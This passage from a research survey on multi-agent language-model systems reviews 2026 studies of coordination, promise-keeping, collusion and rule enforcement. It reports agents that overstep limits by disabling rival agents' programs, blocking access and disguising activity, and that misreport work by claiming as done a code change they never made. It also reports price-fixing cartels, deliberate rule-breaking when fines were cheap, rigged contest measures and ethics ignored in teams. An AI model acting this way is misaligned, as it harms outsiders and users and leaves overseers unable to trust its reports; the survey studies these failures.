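The engineers and their critics are therefore partly arguing about different systems. The Fermat team's success is strong evidence of what one owner can do with many agents, but weak evidence of what agents will do when their owners disagree. Because both kinds of system are called "multi-agent systems", it is easy to assume that a result about one applies to the other.

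Agents with separate owners do not always need a coordinator. Left to Solve is a website that lists 57,410 open mathematical problems, of which 1,939 have been stated in Lean. Anyone can direct an agent to a problem. The agent works on its owner's machine and submits a proof, and a proof checker decides whether it counts. This works because the checker makes trust unnecessary and no participant relies on another to finish on time. If two agents work on the same problem, they waste only some computing. The manufacturer, by contrast, depends on the supplier, because its production line is waiting for the supplier's parts.

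A single owner can also lose the advantage by giving its agents incompatible goals. When Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program in three different languages, they began to sabotage one another. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* reports that some agents running a newer model, with no coordinator to settle the conflict, held a contest to see whose version performed best, and the losers gave up the codebase as agreed.

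Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, more directly compared one agent with several. They built four simulated settings in which several users had to share something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Appointing a team leader and stating clear priorities improved the results when the agents shared a budget. For group food orders, results improved when the software stopped agents from placing an order until they had read their messages.

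A coordinator can thus help agents that serve different people, provided that those people accept it. In a simulation, the experimenters can appoint the leader, but the manufacturer, the supplier and the carrier would have to agree on who runs the coordinator, whose interests come first when 400 parts are missing, and whether it may overrule their own agents. They would also need a way to hold each other to that agreement.

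## Whether language-model agents keep their promises to each other

Firms would have less need to hold each other to agreements if their agents reliably kept those agreements. Theories that base order on agents' own commitments assume that an agent will usually do what it tells others it will, or at least warn them when it can't. In 2026, researchers tested whether language-model agents behave this way by having them write software together, play games and run simulated businesses.

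### Two programmers and one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source projects. Each agent has to add one feature to the same codebase. It works on its own copy and can't see its partner's assignment or changes, but the two can message each other in ordinary language at any time. When both finish, software merges their changes and tests both features. The pair succeeds only if both features pass.

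The two features are always compatible, which the researchers proved by writing joint solutions. But the features affect overlapping code, so agents that ignore each other will often produce conflicting changes. As a baseline, a single agent builds both features.

| Model | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
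| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

Sharing the work reduced the two strongest models' successes by more than 40%. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. In a smaller trial of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication, yet pairs did about as well without a message channel. Messages did help agents avoid editing the same lines. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of pairs produced conflicting edits, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But the agents often agreed on where each would work without agreeing on what the code should do. One pair divided the lines successfully but failed because neither agent mentioned the values its code would use.

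The researchers read 50 failed runs by pairs of agents and attributed each failure to one cause. The most common, at 42%, was that one agent clearly explained its work and the other did not adjust its own plans. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, though this category includes agents that never made an agreement their partner could check. In the remaining 26%, communication broke down, for instance because an agent left a direct question unanswered.

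In a later version of the study, pairs of human developers working under the same restrictions completed nine in ten tasks, while agents completed three in ten. Splitting the work is therefore not the main cause of the agents' failures. Weak programming isn't either, because the best models failed about half the time even on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone. Khatua and colleagues also found that agents had trouble coordinating in real time through version-control tools, which programmers use to combine their changes. This is an ordinary technical weakness that more practice might fix.

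### An ignored warning

Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange from these tests. Two agents were each adding a data type to the same section of a file. Agent A's was called guid and agent B's hash_sha256. Agent A warned that if B put the section header and A's type into B's branch, "that WILL create a merge conflict!" Agent B replied, "I'll add the COMPLETE section (lines 72-81) to my branch", including the header and both types. It went ahead, overwrote A's code and produced an incompatible design.

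Agent B kept its promise. Its reply was a commitment in Jennings's sense because it pledged a course of action, and B then did what it had told A it would do. But B lacked a good convention for reconsidering commitments. Under Jennings's sample convention, an agent drops a commitment when the reason for it no longer holds. B was editing the section so that the merged code would include both features, and A had just told B that the edit would prevent this. Jennings's fuller convention, joint responsibility, would have required the two agents to keep the shared goal and replace the plan. For example, they might have agreed that A would add the whole section and B would leave it alone.

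A public record of promises would not have exposed a breach here, because B had never promised to leave A's lines alone. The agents would first have needed a social commitment such as C(B, A, A adds both types, B leaves lines 72–81 unchanged). Software could then have checked the commitment by comparing two versions of the file.

A recorded promise would have been more useful in another failed run. An agent wrote, "I will add bypass check at lines 100–104, happens FIRST in get()", and later reported the work as done, but the merged code contained no such check. Jennings's social conventions require such a report but don't protect the partner against a false one. The partner could not see the agent's branch, so it had to rely on the report.

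### Results for newer models

The first models tested date from 2025, but the newer Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same gap. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Relic* that a single agent running this model completed 26 of 47 of the tasks, while a pair completed 13. A pair using their Relic system, in which agents turn lessons from past conflicts into rules that software enforces, completed 28. Du and colleagues also excluded 183 of the 652 original tasks as broken, so the first study's success rates may be too low for both single agents and pairs.

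Some models do better in teams. *TeamBench* (2026) tested 13 models in teams whose members had strictly separate roles. Several models that scored poorly alone gained 12 to 20 percentage points, but Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest, rose only from 35.6% to 37.8%, and some models did worse. Fixed roles probably help because they settle in advance who does what, which the pairs in CooperBench had to work out by message.

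The latest models still often fail at teamwork. In *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026), teams of GPT-6.1 Sol agents followed the required workflow in 78.4% of runs but completed the task in only 35.2%. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 47.2% and 20.8%. Every time the newest models failed the check for changing the right files, they had left required files untouched. Some of these failures may reflect weak programming skills, but they show that an agent can go through all the steps of cooperation without doing its part of the work.

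### Keeping one's word when breaking it pays

Unlike the programming partners, who all wanted the same result, the supplier and the manufacturer want different ones, so their agents may gain by breaking a promise. Researchers have used simple games to study such cases.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games. In one, several agents fish in the same lake, where the fish stock collapses if they catch too many. Each agent has a public announcement of how many fish it will catch and then chooses the real number in private. Across all the games, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, usually without mentioning in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

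That figure overstates how often agents betray agreements. The experimenters assigned the announcements, so the models had never chosen to promise anything, and the rules didn't penalize agents for departing from them. In some games an agent could also gain by doing so without making the group worse off. The experiment is better evidence that models follow their payoffs when a statement doesn't bind them.

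In a second experiment, reported in *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents form a private plan, make an announcement and then act, over ten rounds. In the games with the most deception, agents had already privately planned more than 90% of their departures from what they announced. The same model could be honest every time in one game and deviate almost every time in another, so a good record in one kind of task may not carry over to another.

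Some models treated announcements as binding, while others treated them as cheap talk, which commits the speaker to nothing. Groups that mixed the two kinds of model had unequal payoffs from the first round to the last. Designers of agent communication languages gave each message a fixed meaning to prevent this kind of misunderstanding. If a supplier's agent treats "we will deliver by Friday" as a forecast and a manufacturer's agent treats it as a promise, the manufacturer can lose money even though both agents behave as their models normally do.

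Agents also make mistakes about who can cancel a promise. In Singh's model, only the creditor can release the debtor. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested whether language models follow this rule in simulated workplace chats. Smaller models kept acting on promises after the creditor had released them, while larger ones dropped promises when anyone directly told them to. A supplier's agent that did the latter might abandon the manufacturer's order because the carrier told it to. Nearly all the models resumed a cancelled promise when a bystander said to. Stating the rule to the models corrected some of the errors, but others disappeared only when the models were also given the current state of each promise. An agent can keep that information in its own ledger.

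Language-model agents sometimes make promises they cannot keep. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, gave models 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." In the basic set-up, the agent had no tools and would not run again until the user wrote. Four fairly small open-weight models promised the impossible, or claimed to have done it already, in 45.9% of replies, compared with 4.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol. But every model, including GPT-6.1 Sol, sometimes promised an action that it had a tool for and then failed to use the tool. As a remedy, software compared each promise with what the agent was able to do and had flagged replies rewritten. This removed most of the failures and caused fewer needless refusals than a strict instruction did. The promises in the study were made to users, but the same remedy would suit promises between agents.

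### Groups of Claude agents

In August 2026, Anthropic published a series of experiments on groups of Claude agents. Agents searching for security flaws hardly needed promises, because one agent could miss something without undermining another's work. Agents building a computer game in teams depended on each other much more. These teams had 10 to 80 members and 12 hours to work, and larger teams merged a smaller share of their proposed changes. With 80 agents, the Claude Sonnet 4.6 team proposed 876 changes and the Opus 4.6 team proposed 980, and both left most of them unfinished. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview teams merged most of their changes by having agents keep to separate files, and only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with real sharing of files.

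Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same moment. In one run, 18 of 30 agents gave their branches the same name. When agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with repeated requests. In one case they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Commitments to take turns could have prevented this, but the agents needed a channel for making them. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents could communicate but still all adopted the same strategy and defected together.

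Anthropic tested separately whether agents can tell whom to believe. One agent made a series of decisions using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. As that rate rose, agents running Mythos 5 continued to choose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. In another test, four agents each held some of the facts needed for a decision, and the facts they had in common pointed to the wrong answer. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups running other models in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. As in CooperBench, agents that could communicate did not always pass on what mattered or act on what they heard.

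Agents that cooperate well can also harm outsiders. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers with identical costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny through the public listings. Reliable promises would make such a cartel more stable, so anyone who judges agents by whether they keep their promises must also consider what they promised.

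The most serious conflicts arose among three agents, each told to rewrite the same program in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed, and each had up to four hours. The agents mistook one another's work for deliberate obstruction, then disabled each other's programs, blocked access and disguised their own activity. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model. Most of those with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Agents running the Mythos models sometimes locked the others out before agreeing to a truce, which suggests that better conduct did not simply follow from ability.

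In one of the contests that Mythos 5 agents used to settle the matter, the agent that favoured the Rust language looked for measures that would seem neutral but help Rust win. The losing agents honoured the result and so gave up the tasks their own users had set them. A record of the agents' promises to each other would show no breach, although two of the three users did not get what they had asked for.

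### Duties that a team loses

*Why do multi-agent LLM systems fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) groups the failures of language-model teams into three categories: poor specification of the work, poor coordination between agents and poor checking of the result. All three appear in a study of teams that behaved worse than their members would have alone.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethical conduct. Ten tasks asked for consultancy proposals, based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. The other two asked for software, one program to recommend news articles and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. They scored the results from 0 to 1 for business value and for ethics.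 They judged ethics mainly by adherence to the published principles for Claude.

In the consultancy tasks, teams running Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.55 higher than single agents on business value and 0.48 lower on ethics. Single agents refused more often, but refusals explained only about 22% of the ethics gap. Because a language model had done the scoring, the researchers also had people rate 74 proposals. The human raters gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 for ethics and the single agents' proposals 0.72.

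The transcripts suggest how this happened. A manager agent divided the work, and agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections did not consider ethics because nobody had made it part of their task. In Jennings's goal graph, ethical conduct would have been a condition on the whole result but missing from every agent's tree. Some agents raised concerns, but the others ignored them and then left them out of later emails. Under Jennings's basic joint action convention, the objectors had done their part by speaking up, and the rest of the team should then have reconsidered. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the work. One agent approved a plan to promote misinformation even though it had written a more balanced program itself.

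With Opus 4.5, a newer model, the ethics gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. Shen and colleagues found little or no consistent gap with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, although GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams. The effect is therefore real for some models and tasks but can't be assumed for every team.

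### A missing skill or a missing record

These results may mean that agents lack a skill that training will supply. The human pairs in CooperBench succeeded using only messages, so the task doesn't require a special coordination mechanism. Some agent pairs also divided the work clearly and confirmed the division, which suggests that the ability is present but unreliable. The progress from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5 in settling conflicts also supports this interpretation. CooperBench recommends that developers reward coordination during training, and reports that better prompts made only a marginal difference.

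The other reading is that agents need their promises recorded and checked from outside. Even a more perceptive partner could not have discovered the missing bypass check, because it had no access to the other agent's branch. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) found that self-interested agents in a trading game cooperated better when they could make contracts, and best when software could turn the contracts into programs. Such contracts may work less well where nobody can foresee every outcome. The CooperBench researchers also recommend checkable agreements, so they evidently don't think training makes such agreements unnecessary.

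Both readings leave out the possibility that agents are unwilling to cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes agents that were instructed to maximise the group's revenue and could share information without losing anything themselves. Some models performed almost perfectly when software shared the information for them, but withheld it when they could choose. Explicit protocols helped the models that lacked competence, while small payments for sharing helped the uncooperative ones. Recording promises would do little to address unwillingness in an agent that never makes promises.

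The better remedy also depends on who owns the agents. Training may be enough for a company that owns all of them. But the manufacturer cannot inspect how the supplier's agent was trained, and the supplier may change its model without notice. Even if most agents became trustworthy, the manufacturer would still want a record of the order, just as firms with honest staff still sign contracts.

### An experiment to separate the readings

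A fair test would use one base model in two versions, one of which has had extra training in teamwork. Pairs of each version would attempt the CooperBench tasks, half of them with messages alone and half with software that records each promise and checks it against the code. The two readings predict different results:

| Pair | If agents lack a skill | If agents need outside checks |
|---|---|---|
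| Untrained, messages only | Often fails | Often fails |
| Untrained, promises recorded and checked | Still often fails | Usually succeeds |
| Trained, messages only | Usually succeeds | Still often fails |
| Trained, promises recorded and checked | Usually succeeds | Usually succeeds |

The experimenters would have to identify promises in the same way for every pair, or the pairs with a record would appear to make more of them. They would also need some pairs with a written list of promises that nobody checks, because a list may help by reminding the agents what they promised. Some tasks should offer an agent a private reward for breaking its word. Without that reward, the test could show that training helps agents work together towards a shared goal, but not that it makes them keep promises they would gain by breaking.

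Du and colleagues have run an experiment similar to part of this one. New agents' programs passed 25.4% of tests when the agents had no rules from earlier teams, 34.6% when they had the rules as text, and 41.2% when software also enforced the rules. The difference between text and enforcement was 6.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 15.6, so enforcement probably helped, but the size of its effect is uncertain. The experiment tested rules for a whole team rather than promises between its members, and it did not vary the models' training. It is unclear whether anyone has compared training and outside checks in one experiment. The CooperBench tasks are public, so the main expense would be training the second version of the model.

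## Whether outside rules change what language-model agents do

Institutions and incentives are meant to work even among agents that break their commitments, but they can work only if outside rules change what the agents do. In 2026, researchers tested whether such rules change agents' behavior in simulations of markets, an office and a town.

### How two firms can divide a market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, sell the same two products over many rounds. Each model is instructed to maximise its firm's long-run profit, and its prompt includes recent output, prices and profits, along with the model's own notes. The firms cannot send each other messages.

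They can still collude by each leaving one product to the other, which is more profitable for both. In an earlier study, which the researchers set out to replicate, the price of each product is 100 − Q/2 dollars, where Q is the total output of that product. Firm 1 can make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and firm 2's costs are reversed. In equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, both products sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, it can sell 60 units at $70 and earn $1,800.

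The researchers measured collusion by the shape of the market. Concentration is the sum of the squares of the firms' shares in a product, so it is 0.5 when two firms sell equal amounts and 1 when one firm sells everything. Specialisation is the standard deviation of a firm's output across the two products, divided by the average. Because honest firms also specialise when their costs differ, each measure counts only as an excess over its equilibrium value:

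excess = (observed − equilibrium) / equilibrium

In the example, a complete division of the market raises concentration from 0.537 to 1, a relative excess of 0.86, and specialisation from 0.27 to 1, a relative excess of about 2.7. The two excesses place each run in a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). An excess above 0.8 in concentration or 1.5 in specialisation is enough for tier 4.

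### Forbidding collusion and fining it

The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, a notice in the prompt prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned that someone might monitor the firms, but nothing happened to a firm that ignored it. In the third, software checked each firm's output against a public rulebook. It could warn a firm, then fine it 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspend it. A firm that behaved well for long enough regained its standing, and each firm received a notice of its status every round.

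Each condition had 90 runs, 15 for each of six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three pairings matched a model with a copy of itself, and the other three matched two different models.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier, all runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average tier, two GPT-5 Mini firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
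| Average tier, two Grok-4 Fast firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Average tier, two Gemini 2.5 Flash firms | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |

The written prohibition made no reliable difference to collusion. Grok firms colluded less under it, but GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings. The software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Firms received at least one sanction in 81 of the 90 runs, so the rules usually worked by correcting firms rather than deterring them from the start.

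It is less clear that the fines caused the change. The notices also advised firms to "diversify across commodities", which is almost exactly what the score rewards. A firm could follow that advice and still keep its total output low enough to raise prices. No condition separated the advice from the fines. The researchers also adjusted the fines in pilot runs until severe collusion fell, whereas the text of the prohibition was fixed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the whole package changed what the firms did, but only weak evidence about which part mattered.

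### When a written rule is enough

In other settings, a written rule can work by itself. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The prompt stated that an environmental regulation "now requires" certified vendors for purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. Ten of the twelve models chose a certified vendor every time.

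The researchers then also told the models that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Five models still complied every time, but compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B. Breaking the rule saved $2,400, the same amount as the fine, so it was profitable on average because the fine was unlikely. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price.

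In the loading-slot game, a fine that was too small failed to deter violations, but for some language models such a fine is worse than none. A market operator who cannot make violations unprofitable may do better to state the rule as a command without a penalty.

The purchasing rule was probably easier to follow than the ban on collusion because a single choice satisfies it, while a firm in the Cournot market has to judge how much specialisation is too much. Even so, a manager's request to save money, or news that another firm had escaped an audit, led to many violations of the purchasing rule. Across all the tests, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best.

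### Blocking and punishing

Regimentation blocks forbidden actions before they take effect, so it does not depend on how an agent weighs a fine. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) compared it with punishment in a simulated town whose inhabitants, all running a Grok model, could hit people, steal and set fire to buildings. Under regimentation, the software blocked 341 attempted crimes in 18 runs, and no crime succeeded.

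When the software allowed crimes and sanctioned the offenders afterwards, the sanctions did not change the offenders' behaviour. In one of the studies, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Some offenders also retaliated against the agents that had reported them.

The first result follows from the design. The second shows little about ordinary agents, because 54 of the 57 sanctions in that study went to a single agent whose prompt had pushed it towards crime. Crime among the other agents was lower when the shared record made reports easier to prove. Another reason for caution is that Hyland-Wood and colleagues helped to design the protocol they tested, although they registered their plans in advance and published their code and data.

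Leaving punishment to the agents looks less promising. In a game described in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four agents decide how much to pay into a common fund. Letting them spend money to punish one another did not raise contributions for models of any size, although it supports cooperation in experiments with people. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites a similar study in which some reasoning models explicitly planned to live off the others' contributions. An institution has good reason to give the job of punishing cheats to software with no stake in the outcome, because an agent that punishes a cheat bears the cost while everyone else benefits.

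### Recognising a rule

An agent might also break a rule because it does not realise the rule applies. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, tested this with 30 short stories about five everyday norms, such as knocking before entering a room and not littering. In some stories a character follows the norm, and in others someone breaks it and bystanders ignore, advise or scold the offender. Five models answered eight questions about each story, including what the norm was and whether anyone had broken it. Their average accuracy was 95%, but it fell to 84% when the same stories were presented as comic strips.

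The models had the most trouble with stories in which someone punishes bystanders for failing to punish an offender. Their median accuracy on these stories was 75% for text and pictures combined. A language model supervising a market's inspectors would need to understand this kind of rule.

Two of the researchers decided which answers were correct. The norms also appear many times in any model's training data, whereas a market's own rules would be less familiar. But few violations seem to result from a failure to recognise a rule. In the purchasing experiment, the models broke the regulation more than 6,000 times, and their stated reasoning mentioned it in 96% of those cases.

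### Conventions that nobody designed

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly also develop habits of their own, which may agree with a designer's rules or conflict with them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied such emergent conventions with the naming game:

1. Software picks two agents at random from a population, usually of 24.
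2. Each agent chooses a name from a list, usually of ten letters, without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent remembers its last five rounds, and the game repeats with a new pair.

Each agent is prompted to maximise its own points and isn't told that there is a population. Yet with every model tested, the whole population came to use one name, in most cases by the time each agent had played about 30 times. Populations of 200 agents did the same.

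When agents could choose only between the names Q and M, single agents showed no significant preference on their first move, but populations of Llama 3 agents settled on M in all 40 runs. The bias came from how agents reacted to failure. After a Llama 3.1 agent failed to match twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped in that history, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Small differences of this kind accumulate as agents respond to one another, and testing one agent on its first move cannot reveal them.

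Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn settled conventions by adding committed agents, which always use the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took.

| Model | Runs that settled on M, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to replace Q with M | Committed agents needed to replace M with Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 40 | 1 of 48 (2%) | 6 of 48 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 | None | 10 of 24 (42%) |
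| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 36 | 11 of 24 (46%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |

Llama 3.1 populations that started out using Q abandoned it without any pressure. In comparable experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25%.

Later work used much larger populations, in which simple programs copied the choices a model would make. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found that chance matters less as a population grows. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026), each agent had a fixed set of partners. In a network where a few agents had many partners, the median share of committed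 agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% if they held the best-connected positions, 16% if scattered at random and 35% if they held the worst-connected positions.

### Rules that compete with habits

Suppose that a market's rule counts parts as delivered when the manufacturer signs for them, but the agents have got used to writing "delivered" when a lorry leaves the factory. An agent that follows the rule alone will be misunderstood by its partners. The naming game's payoffs give an idea of how large a fine would have to be to change this. If a fraction f of the other agents use the official meaning, an agent expects 100f − 50(1 − f) points from using it too, and 100(1 − f) − 50f from keeping to the habit. The habit therefore pays more by

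150 − 300f

When nobody follows the rule, the average fine for using the old meaning must exceed 150 points. When a quarter of agents follow it, 75 is enough, and once half do, no fine is needed. So a designer might need heavy enforcement only for a short time.

The committed-agent experiments show that real models don't follow this calculation closely. Claude populations switched when 21% of agents were committed, long before switching was to their advantage, while Llama 2 populations could hold out even when more than half were. None of these experiments set a fine against a convention, so we can only guess how the two would interact. A designer can find out which convention a population favours by running it at full size before the market opens. If the official meaning is also the favoured one, a few compliant agents in well-connected positions may be enough to establish it, though a hostile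 firm could use the same positions to undo it easily.

The firms in the Cournot experiment were under the enforced rules from the first round, so its results do not show whether fines can break up collusion that is already established. In a small pilot reported in *Sticky Collusion* (2026), pairs of GPT-6-Luna sellers came to collude on price in three of five markets, and each of the three was then continued for ten more periods. Prices stayed at the collusive level in all 30 periods when the same two sellers continued, but in only 9 when a new agent replaced one of them. The collusion therefore depended partly on the pair's shared history, but replacing one seller did not restore competition, because the newcomers set even higher prices.

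An electronic institution can sometimes enforce a rule whatever the agents' habits are. For example, if it marks an order as delivered only when it receives the manufacturer's signature, their habits no longer affect payment. Habits are harder to control where the software has to accept ordinary language, as when two agents discuss what counts as a reasonable substitute.

### Norms without a designed mind

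*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) objects to applying classical norm theory to language models at all. Researchers on normative multi-agent systems usually say that a norm has emerged when a set share of the population adopts a behaviour through a mechanism specified in advance, such as learning or punishment. Anagnou and Salge argue that this definition "presupposes a designed cognitive mechanism" in the agents. It suits researchers who built their agents and know how a sanction affects the agents' decisions, but nobody knows how a sanction affects a language model's decisions.

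Their alternative definition is based only on behaviour. A pattern is a norm if agents share it, if they maintain it by rewarding or punishing one another through something each acts as if it cares about, and if similar groups could have settled on a different pattern. A researcher can test the second condition by removing the agents' means of rewarding and punishing one another and seeing whether the pattern disappears. The naming game meets all three conditions in small populations. It fails the third in very large ones, which always settle on the same word. Anagnou and Salge also point out that the experimenters created the stakes by awarding points, so the game reveals little about what language models would treat as important without points.

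The objection is serious for any theory that places norms in an agent's reasoning. It is much weaker against electronic institutions, whose designers never assumed they could see inside the agents. AMELI checks only messages, and the enforced rules in the Cournot market responded only to output.

Part of the objection still applies to fines, which change behaviour only if the agent acts as if losing money matters. The agents in the Cournot market did, because each model was prompted to pursue profit. A purchasing agent whose only instruction is to get a good deal might not connect a fine with its task. Anagnou and Salge warn that a language model may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to improve, and then carry on as before, so an institution has to judge agents by what they do after the sanction.

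### How far two simulated firms can take us

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) observes that experiments of this kind often involve only two agents and a fixed protocol, so they lack the scale and freedom of an open society of agents. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their market has no contracts, private information or new entrants, and that firms might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds. They recommend trials with three or more firms that can talk to each other. Such trials would be a harder test, since Anthropic's simulated sellers quickly used a private channel to fix prices.

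The simulated institution could also see every unit each firm produced and take a firm's entire profit for a round without a court or an appeal. Real institutions often lack these powers. The operator of the parts market has nearly the same powers at settlement, but not on Wednesday, when only the supplier can see the forecast.

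## Who answers for agents with different owners

An electronic institution can partly settle the parts order by itself. If only 600 of the 1,000 parts arrive, it pays the supplier £3,000 and returns £2,000 to the manufacturer. But the manufacturer's assembly line may stand idle on Monday without the other 400, and the software has no rule about who should bear that cost. A company that owned all the agents could find out what went wrong and absorb the loss. Here, three firms and a market operator each control only part of the system, so someone needs the right to demand an explanation and the power to make the firm at fault pay.

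### What accountability involves

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) surveys accountability across several disciplines and describes it as a relationship between a party that gives an account of its conduct and a party entitled to demand one. Accountability is narrower than responsibility. For example, if two strangers marry because a third passenger left the bus seat between them empty, that passenger is partly responsible for the marriage but does not have to account for it to anyone.

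The process has three phases. First, the party under scrutiny explains what it did. The other party then questions it, and the party under scrutiny can defend itself. Finally, the other party judges what happened and decides what should follow. There are four kinds of remedy: putting the failure right, punishing whoever caused it, compensating the victim, and preventing a recurrence. For the parts order, these could mean delivering the missing 400 parts, fining the supplier, paying for the idle assembly line, and changing how the supplier reports its forecasts.

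Cranefield and Oren argue that norms and commitments are not enough to provide all this. A record of commitments can show that the supplier broke its promise, but not why, or how to prevent it from happening again. In their hypothetical example, a human operator supervises relief robots from several countries after an earthquake. A delivery robot meets an obstacle that is not on its map and arrives hours late. When the operator asks why it did not request a new aerial survey, it replies that its rules allow this only when the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour and has the mapping drones fly more often, which postpones their maintenance. A few days later several drones break down, and the operator has to explain that decision to a supervisor.

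The operator could question every robot because they all worked under the same supervision. The manufacturer has no right to question the supplier's agent unless the supplier agrees or a court orders it. Cranefield and Oren want agents from different organisations to be able to demand accounts from one another and give them. That would help the manufacturer find out what happened, but the agent's explanation would be of limited use if nobody could make the supplier act on any resulting judgment.

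### A principal for every agent

The most direct way to provide that power is to make a person or firm answer for each agent. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, finds the idea in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*. Hobbes called a representative an "actor" and the person represented the "author", who is bound by any agreement the actor makes with the author's authority. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly recommends that an identifiable party answer for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails that constrain it. An opinion article in Undark (2026) calls the path from an agent's action back to a person an "answerability chain". Anyone following it should be able to find out who authorised the agent, who could have prevented the action, and who must take responsibility afterwards.

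One reason to look for a person or firm to hold responsible is that penalties have little effect on software. In 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed letting AI agents own and manage companies. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) reports the historian Yuval Noah Harari's objection that an agent has neither money to lose nor a body to imprison. The supplier, by contrast, has money to lose and directors who can be punished.

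California's AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). Under this law, a supplier sued over harm its agent caused could not simply blame the agent's judgment, though it could still argue with the agent's developer about who should bear the cost.

It is harder to hold a principal responsible when nobody knows whose agent acted. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) argues that the law must identify which agent acted before it can assign liability. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents.

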